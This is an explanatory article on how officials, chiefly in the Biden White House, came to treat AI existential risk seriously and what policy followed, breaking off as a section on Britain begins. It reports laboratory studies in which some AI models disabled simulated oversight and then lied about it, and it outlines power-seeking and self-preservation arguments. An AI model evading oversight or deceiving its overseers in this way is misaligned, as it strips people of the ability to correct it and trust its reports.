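# Government officials who came to take AI existential risk seriously, and what their change did to policy

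## What counts as a change of mind about AI and extinction

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its own future. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the mathematician I. J. Good all raised versions of this worry early in the computer's history. Since 2023 several governments that had laughed at, ignored or played down the warning have built institutions and rules to deal with dangerous AI. The Biden White House and the British government did so in 2023. The second Trump administration dismissed such warnings in 2025 and partly reversed itself in 2026.

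Press accounts of these episodes often don't distinguish between an official's alarm about AI-assisted hacking, an official's belief that AI could end humanity, and a change in what the government does. Any of these can happen without the others.

### The argument for existential risk

The argument that AI poses an existential risk starts from systems more capable than people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), gives a leading version. It describes systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and would understand the world accurately enough to account for how power over people would affect those plans.

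AI systems may also develop goals that differ from ours, because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a software agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A "goal" here means a pattern in what the system does, and doesn't imply consciousness.

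Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable AI planner with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to seek them and to resist correction. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith compared the result with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to stop it. If they failed, humans might die out, or might live on with no say in what happened next.

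Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage.
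5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The probability that all six premises are true is the product of their conditional probabilities, P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. Carlsmith arrived at about 5% in 2021 and had raised the figure above 10% by May 2022. Assigning 80% to every premise gives 26%, and assigning 60% gives just under 5%. An official who calls extinction unlikely may therefore still think each premise is more likely than not. A government may also decide that a 5% chance is high enough to justify spending on the risk.

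The weakest step in the argument may be the move from "power is useful" to "the system will take it", which Thorstad (2026) attacks in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument requires a wide range of AI systems to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whatever the harm to people, and Thorstad finds that the leading informal arguments and mathematical theorems do not establish this. He also put a classic thought experiment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons.

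That exchange is evidence against the older picture of a machine too literal-minded to understand what people want. It is weaker evidence about conduct, since a model can answer a hypothetical question well without having to act on its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory studies in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so.

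In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the systems assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on this risk, though their verdict is cautious.

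Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. There was no scientific consensus on the risk in 2023 or 2025, so an official who dismissed it then and took it seriously later was revising a judgement about something uncertain.

### Misuse is a separate risk

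Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or by making biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Vetting customers, blocking dangerous requests and prosecuting offenders work against misuse, but they do little about a system that its own developer cannot correct.

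The evidence for misuse is also far stronger. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. An official can act on this evidence without holding any view about whether AI could outwit humanity.

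Some of the abilities that evaluators measure are relevant to both risks. Skill at hacking helps a criminal, and it would also help an AI system that resisted being shut down. So when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed US officials in April 2026, only what they said could show which danger they had in mind.

### The two warnings of 2023

Officials faced two public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023. The first, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published in March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. It also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm. The letter has since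 received more than 31,000 signatures.

The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation, but it did not use the word "extinction". An official could reply to it sincerely and at length by talking only about employment.

The open letter's date is also unclear. The institute's page gives 22 March, while *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. A minister's remark of 25 March therefore might or might not be a response to the letter.

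The second warning was explicitly about extinction. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. It also separated immediate risks, such as malicious use, from the threat that future systems could pose to human existence.

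The letter called for a pause, but the statement proposed no particular policy. Officials could reject a pause and still accept the sentence about extinction, or praise the sentence and do nothing. So a government's response to the letter is poor evidence of what it thought about extinction.

### A scale of public positions

Most of what officials have said publicly about AI and extinction fits one of six positions, ordered here by how much of the existential-risk claim the speaker accepts.

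| Position | What the official does in public |
|---|---|
| Ridicule | Treats the warning as a joke, or the people who give it as cranks |
| Dismissal | Gives a reason to set the warning aside: it is speculative, remote or a distraction |
| Silence | Speaks or publishes on AI policy and leaves the risk out |
| Concern about misuse | Warns that people could do grave harm with AI |
| Concern about loss of control | Warns that people might be unable to stop or correct AI systems |
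| Concern about extinction | Warns that AI could end the human species |

Calling people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" is ridicule. So is laughing at the question, as happened at a White House briefing in March 2023, provided that the official joined in. Dismissal differs from ridicule in offering a premise that can be checked. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, described policymakers as inclined to treat the concern as overblown, and largely approved. It argued for addressing other harms first on the grounds that progress towards general intelligence had slowed. That claim has not held up well. Within seven months, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described significant gains in mathematics, coding and science from systems that use more computing power on intermediate steps. The commentary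 did accept that governments and developers must eventually address the risk, and many officials who dismiss it likewise argue that it can wait.

Silence ranks above dismissal only because it leaves the question open. A silent minister may privately be more scornful than one who argues back.

The top two steps are separate because one harm can occur without the other. A system that nobody can stop might wreck a power grid and kill no one. Carlsmith treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as distinct premises for the same reason, and Thorstad points to philosophers who would deny the second even if they accepted the first. An official can also belong on the top step without holding the view below it. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague that kills everyone, for example, belongs there even though the cause would be misuse. The working rule is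 to place each official on the highest step that their plain words support on a given date.

Clara Venn, an invented minister, publishes a national AI strategy in April that covers job losses and biased algorithms but not criminal use of AI. In May she tells an interviewer that people who fear extinction by AI have watched too many films. In August criminals use a chatbot to break into hospital computers. In September Venn warns parliament that gangs are using AI as a weapon, and says the hospital attack changed her mind. In October she signs an agreement with developers to test new models for hacking ability before release, and a newspaper reports that she has woken up to the AI apocalypse. On the scale, she has moved from ridicule to concern about misuse, but she has said nothing about extinction since the May interview.

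### What a case needs

A shift, in the strict sense, is a documented change in which a named official or office stops ridiculing, dismissing or ignoring a risk and starts treating it as a reason to act. Four pieces of evidence establish that a shift happened.

The first test is a dated statement about the same risk from before the change. Silence can count, but only where the official had an occasion to speak, such as a national AI strategy that covers other dangers and omits this one. The second is a dated statement from after the change. The third is an event, briefing or demonstration that the official, or a reporter with sources, connects to the change. This is usually the weakest of the four, because people simplify their own stories in retrospect and several things tend to happen in the same month. The fourth is a policy act that can be traced to the official or office through a signature,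 a rule issued under that office's authority, or reporting on who pushed for it. Venn passes on misuse, because her April strategy dealt with other dangers and left out crime, but she fails the second test on extinction.

Evidence of a change of mind must include an official's words as well as acts, because we cannot infer a belief from a policy and then use that belief to explain the policy. Plümer's *When does policy learning lead to policy change?* cites Colin Bennett and Michael Howlett, who complained in 1992 that researchers may detect that policymakers have learned something only because policy has changed. Plümer separates changes in beliefs, in preferences about what to do and in policy output, and argues that each may fail to lead to the next. A minister may come to fear loss of control of AI and still prefer no regulation, or may want regulation and fail to get it. Plümer also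 cites a study of Italian towns running a food-stamp programme during the Covid-19 pandemic, which found cases of change without learning.

The same can happen in a ministry. One director calls the warnings science fiction and later leaves the job. The next director, who has never spoken on the subject, signs a testing agreement. The ministry has changed its position even though nobody in it is known to have changed their mind. Elections can have the same effect on a larger scale. An office can also change its position because a legislature, a court or a foreign rival forces it to.

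Public statements are weak evidence of private belief, even when the same person made both the earlier and the later one. Officials speak for a government, to an audience, from a text that others have cleared, so they may understate or overstate their concern. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk partly because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, so some early silence may have hidden real concern. Once alarm is respectable, an official may feign it to win a budget or to justify a measure against a rival country.

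Historians can sometimes compare what leaders said in public with what they said in private. Saddam Hussein recorded his private discussions, and PsyPost's *Saddam Hussein — a sincere dictator?* (2014) describes research that used the transcripts to study how closely his public rhetoric matched them. Few serving officials leave such a record that researchers can access. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) examines more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963 to study how the White House judged Soviet resolve. It found that public statements were noisier than private ones, and that actions influenced the White House more than either. The study measured what persuaded American officials about an adversary, not whether the adversary was sincere, but it supports giving actions more weight than speeches.

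### How a view becomes executive policy

An official's opinion changes policy only when someone with authority turns it into an instruction, a contract, a rule or a bargain. In the United States the most visible instrument is the executive order, a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. A president can order only what the Constitution or an existing statute allows, and usually cannot place new duties on private companies unless a statute authorizes it. The next president can revoke the order on the first day in office, though the staff agencies have hired and the reports they have collected may remain.

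Agency agreements rank lower. An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, can agree with a developer to test a model before its public release. Either side can usually withdraw, and if the agency loses its staff or its director loses interest, it can let the testing lapse without announcing anything.

Export controls have more force because the Commerce Department can require a licence to sell advanced chips or other listed technology abroad, and companies that ignore the requirement face penalties. Congress grants this power, but the department writes the rules, and Congress has exempted most of them from the usual public comment. An administration can therefore tighten or withdraw a control quickly. It can also leave the rule in place and grant more licences.

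Voluntary commitments are the easiest to obtain, since companies help to write them and no court enforces them. They work as long as a company fears embarrassment or expects legislation if it breaks them. British ministers can similarly publish a policy paper, set up an institute inside a department or strike an agreement with a company without an Act of Parliament, and their successors can drop any of these just as freely. A voluntary commitment may end simply because a new minister never asks about it, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature.

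## The Biden White House, from laughter in March 2023 to a reporting order

The White House published a position on superintelligent AI more than six years before the subject drew laughter in its briefing room in March 2023. The position appeared in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the National Science and Technology Council released that October, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, so its report is a fair baseline for what the American government thought before the current wave of AI.

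### The position in 2016

The council accurately described how an AI system able to design a better one might start a chain of improvements that left humans far behind, after which humans might lose control of their future or die out. It noted that science-fiction writers had long used this scenario and that some industry leaders had recently raised it. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

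The reasoning was partly about timing. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. In a covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called such AI very unlikely within 20 years. A footnote gave a wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, though it took 40.

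The council also argued that in the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term ones. This is a good argument except for measures that make sense mainly because a future system might be very dangerous, and that nobody needs for a problem like fixing a biased loan program. Biden's 2023 executive order included two such measures. It told companies to give advance notice of enormous training runs and to report the results of tests of whether their models could copy themselves.

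The 2016 report counts as dismissal on the scale of public positions, though a mild one, since the council allowed that prudence required "some attention" to the possibility. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that the officials knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

The report is a baseline for an office, not for the people who later worked in it. Joe Biden was vice president at the time, but he didn't write it. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which his White House published in October 2022, is closer to his own administration's starting point. The 73-page document covers privacy, discrimination and unfair algorithms in areas such as credit. It leaves out extinction and the possibility that people might lose control of AI, though both would have fitted, so it counts as silence in the sense used here.

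### The briefing of 30 March 2023

Peter Doocy, the White House correspondent of Fox News, raised AI near the end of a long briefing that had covered a school shooting and Russia's arrest of the American reporter Evan Gershkovich. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that he began with a serious question. He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people thought AI posed profound risks and wanted the government to regulate it, and he asked whether it would.

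Jean-Pierre asked whether he meant the letter "released yesterday". He did. The letter was the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, and her remark is some evidence that it was published on 29 March. She replied that the Blueprint directly addressed several of the challenges the letter raised, that a comprehensive process was under way, and that she had nothing to announce. The Blueprint covers discrimination and privacy, but her polite answer did not address the letter's most alarming passage, which asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation.

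Doocy then said that an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believed "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, who had just argued in *Time* that the open letter asked for too little. The institute had been trying to interest the White House for years. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduced the passage that ranked superintelligence low among the government's priorities.

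Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and said his delivery was "quite something". He said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She went back to the Blueprint and the process, and added that the White House had seen the letter and understood its concerns. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said, "We are taking this very seriously." She then called his summary very dramatic, to more laughter, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter introduced a follow-up about Gershkovich as "a little more serious topic".

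Doocy built the question as a joke, following a prediction of universal death with a deadpan understatement, and while laughing, Jean-Pierre commented only on how he told it. She was therefore mocking the question more than the risk. Her conduct still puts the exchange on the step called ridicule, because she joined in the joke, though her words alone would support only silence. She gave no reason to doubt Yudkowsky and no sign of agreeing with him, and she avoided his claim by answering about "the letter", which never mentions extinction. She was speaking for an administration, so the exchange tells us little about what she believed herself.

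Press coverage made the scene look more contemptuous than it was. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* began its transcript after the serious question and left out the serious answer. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) wrongly attributed the open letter to Yudkowsky's institute. Both articles also said the briefing was on a Friday, but it was on a Thursday.

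Five days later Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss AI. The White House described the subject as rights, safety, responsible innovation and appropriate safeguards, according to Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address* (2023). Afterwards reporters asked Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen. It could be," he answered, according to the transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*. He didn't laugh off the question, though he said nothing about what the danger might be.

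### How Biden came to care about AI

President Biden may already have been impressed by AI when his press secretary laughed about it. In March 2023, Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him ChatGPT, she told *WIRED* in an interview that the newsletter Ben's Bites carried. Biden first asked about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware because, Quartz reported, he had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts. The ceremony was on 21 March, so the demonstration took place in the last week and a half of the month, either before or after the briefing.

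The two of them had ChatGPT explain the lawsuit to a first-grader and then write a Supreme Court brief about it. Prabhakar also showed him an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, behind the Oval Office desk. According to a second-hand summary of the interview on this.kiji.is, Biden was amazed and then told his staff to address the risks. The demonstration had little to do with extinction. It showed how capable AI was, and that seems to have persuaded Biden that the technology was important.

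Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the fullest account of the president's worries about AI, and almost all of those he described were about misuse. Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", Reed told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*. Biden had seen fake images of himself and had heard software turn three seconds of a person's voice into an invented conversation. He worried about old people getting a call from a scammer who sounded like a relative. He also thought that government had responded too late to social media, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake.

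On 1 June 2023, two days after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met leading AI scientists and that some of them were very worried AI could overtake human thinking. At the United Nations that September, he said we should make sure that we govern the technology and not the other way round. This was closer to a view of his own than the June remark, which only reported other people's fear, although a speechwriter may have supplied the line.

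Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Reed, who told Boak and O'Brien about it. The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The dates don't support the idea, which grew out of this story, that Tom Cruise was responsible for American AI policy. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, more than two months after the White House had called in the heads of the AI companies and nine days before it announced their commitments. Reed also assumed that Biden was already worried. The film may have added a picture of an AI acting on its own, which is missing from the rest of Reed's list.

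### Reed, Zients, Prabhakar and Buchanan

Biden and Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, put Reed in charge of AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of Reed, begins with a meeting he hosted in the spring of 2023 with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up in 2018. They told him that the new systems would soon exploit holes in computer code instantly and mimic a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris said society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media.

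Reed said the meeting hardened his belief that AI would shake American life, so he already held that belief to some degree. He had worked for a campaign group on children and the internet, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay that called for repealing the law shielding online platforms from liability for their users' posts. He repeated the three-second figure in October when he explained Biden's alarm to reporters, which suggests that he remembered the briefing, though he may have got the figure from Microsoft, which had publicised a voice-cloning system with the same specification in January.

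Reed said that voice cloning kept him up at night because people might stop answering the phone. He said the White House did worry about home-made biological weapons, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". It would be odd for anyone who thinks AI might kill millions of people to rank the two equally, so Reed is a poor example of an official who came to fear extinction. He acted quickly because he thought he had seen the same mistake before.

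Zients pushed for speed. He recalled Biden telling him that they had to move as fast as the technology or faster, not at a normal government pace. Reed chaired a White House meeting on AI, scheduled three times a week, whose regulars included Prabhakar and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Biden also took his own questions to Prabhakar, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, compared AI policy to a decathlon in which officials don't get to choose their events, as quoted in Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*. The comparison fits the order, which covers a very wide range of issues.

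No known earlier statement shows Reed, Zients, Prabhakar or Buchanan dismissing existential risk, though any of them may have done so on a panel or in an interview that nobody remembers. The usual story, in which a White House that laughed at the apocalypse later came to believe in it, therefore lacks a named person who is known to have done both. Reed comes nearest to a documented change. He supervised the Blueprint, which left out the gravest risks, and a year later he led the work on an order that included some of them. Jean-Pierre laughed, but no one has reported that she helped draft policy.

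### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 4 May 2023 the White House brought in Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Officials told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text, and on 21 July Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September.

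The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. The tests were to cover hacking, bias, help with biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could copy itself. The self-copying test comes directly from the literature on loss of control, and it appeared in a White House document less than four months after the laughter in March.

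The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so the companies did not have to do anything about GPT-4. They carried no penalties, and some critics called them toothless. Officials replied that this was what they could get in a month. The commitments were still useful because they gave officials a list of tests that the industry had already accepted. When Biden later made companies report test results on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, those companies could hardly call the request outlandish.

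### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Four days earlier, he had gone through it with his aides in the Oval Office and let the 30-minute meeting run to 70 minutes. The text published in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers workers, privacy, civil rights, competition, immigration and many other subjects. Its opening statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction.

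Section 4.2 was the part of the order that bound AI developers. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for statutory authority. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that presidents could steer industry towards defence needs and demand information from companies about what they could supply. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to use this power, within 90 days, to make developers report to the federal government.

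Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act for shortages of goods such as steel and ammunition, and that there was no shortage of chatbots. The order presented the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and critical infrastructure. That seems a stretch, but using the Act to license or ban models would have been a bigger one. Biden asked only for information, and nothing in section 4.2 allowed the government to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

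The duty fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
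- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example matters most here because it describes loss of control, in a legally binding instruction, as a national security danger on a level with nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

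Companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from spies and thieves. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. With the test results, they had to explain what they had done about the problems. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on these tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

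Under a separate requirement, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they meant to train a dangerous model on it. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. He did this under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers threats from abroad.

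### The computing thresholds

No one can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order needed a way to tell in advance which projects to watch. It used the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
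- any cluster in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order doesn't explain why, but such models are usually far smaller than chatbots, and a small one could still help someone design a pathogen.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 4.6×10²⁶ to train Grok-3. By these estimates, GPT-4 used about a fifth of the general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Grok-3 used about 4.6 times the threshold. The smallest reportable cluster, running at its full speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, would need about 2.3 days to train GPT-4 and 53 days to train Grok-3.

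| Training run | Operations | Share of the threshold | Time on a 10²⁰ cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10²⁵ | 0.2 | 2.3 days |
| A model exactly at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 1 | 11.6 days |
| Grok-3 | 4.6×10²⁶ | 4.6 | 53 days |

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that maximum, training a model at the threshold would take 29 days. A cluster of this size needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the best widely available chip of 2023, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

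So Biden set the reporting threshold at five times the computing power used to train GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, which exempted existing products and targeted the next generation. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, about a month after Donald Trump revoked the order. The rule could still have applied to companies before then, because it covered planned training as well as finished models. The Commerce Department began using the Act to demand reports in early 2024. In September it proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never completed the rule.

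The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. Developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, and a model just under the threshold may be more capable than one just above it. A company could even build a model that met every part of the order's definition, including deception, and owe no report because training it took too few operations. But a company can calculate the number before it starts training, and in 2023 only a few very rich companies could get near the threshold. It was probably good enough for a first attempt at finding out which companies were building which models, provided that someone kept updating the number, as the order required.

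### Kamala Harris and the word "existential"

Vice President Kamala Harris made the administration's most direct public statement on existential risk on 1 November 2023, in a speech at the American embassy in London. She was in Britain for the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. She began with cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed biological weapons, and said people call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She called them profound and said they demanded global action.

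Then she argued that the word "existential" should cover more. She described an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them, and added that a flood of AI-generated falsehoods might be existential for democracy.

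Her argument had support from labour and civil rights groups, which had pressed the White House all year to deal with harms that AI was already causing, particularly through police use of facial recognition. Biden had met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June and told them to take as long as they needed. Many of them thought that talk of extinction suited the AI companies because it drew attention away from real products to imaginary machines.

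The reply is that "existential risk" already had a useful meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A wrongful imprisonment is terrible, but lawyers, family and courts may one day free the prisoner, and other people can change the law so that it doesn't happen again. After extinction, nobody would be left to do any of this. The two kinds of harm also need different remedies. Audits and a right of appeal would help the man who lost his health coverage, but they wouldn't help with a system that its developer can't shut down. If "existential" covers both, a government could say it is tackling existential risk while spending its whole budget on appeals, without making extinction any less likely.

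The reply is right about what "existential" means. Harris could have made a stronger argument about priorities without redefining the term, which is that harms with living victims have a claim on a government's attention that forecasts don't. Before making her argument, she had also accepted in plain words that AI could endanger humanity's existence, which puts her on the top step of the scale of public positions. Very few senior American officials did so in 2023, though people remember her speech for changing the subject. Her concern was misuse, and she spoke of weapons in human hands rather than machines that escape control.

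### The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 memorandum

Harris used the same speech to announce the US AI Safety Institute. Congress did not create it by statute. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, a laboratory that writes technical standards and has no power to impose penalties. In February 2024 the department chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order, to direct the institute.

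In April the institute hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and a year earlier he had said in an interview that he saw perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans died. His appointment did more than any presidential remark had to establish belief in existential risk inside the American government. But Christiano had held such views for years, so his appointment isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

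In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that let the institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1. The reporting order entitled the government to the results of the companies' own tests, while these agreements let government staff run tests themselves. This gave the government better evidence, but either company could withdraw from its agreement.

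On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. It also required the institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last two abilities feature in the argument that humans could lose control of AI. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

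In most of the memorandum, Biden instead directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and made it a priority to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. Officials who wanted to contain dangerous AI and officials who wanted to beat China could both support it, and it's hard to tell from the text which group mattered more.

### Jake Sullivan's warning

Sullivan, who had overseen the memorandum as national security adviser, called two journalists in January 2025, three days before he left office, to warn the country about AI. In the column that resulted, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead. He said that if the United States got it wrong, the results could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative". He had in mind many more people gaining access to extremely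 powerful weapons, huge job losses and a flood of misinformation.

He was most troubled that AI was in the hands of private companies, which were building it outside the system of security clearances. Governments had controlled the early development of nuclear weapons and space flight. He said the government and the companies would need a new kind of relationship, though he did not know whether it would amount to regulation and support or to something more ambitious. He also thought Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping, China's leader, on a global framework for AI, as earlier presidents had done with rivals over nuclear weapons.

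"I personally am not an AI doomer," Sullivan said. He believed that America could seize the opportunities if it managed the risks. Every danger he is quoted as naming is either misuse or disruption. The column also mentions the possibility of inadvertently unleashing something with capabilities nobody had anticipated, but this is the journalists' summary of his view. Judging by his quoted words, he was mainly concerned about misuse. He took the risks much more seriously than his colleague at the podium had in March 2023, but did not go as far as Yudkowsky.

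The two journalists, who had talked to many of Biden's senior officials on background, wrote that in private every conversation came back to China. By their account, the officials did worry about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but they judged each move by whether it kept China from winning, and this was why they had restricted exports of advanced chips. If that account is right, fear of a rival shaped the administration's most forceful measures more than fear of AI did, though Sullivan gave equal weight to both in his own warning. The new president rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records.

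## Britain in 2023: from a light-touch white paper to a safety summit

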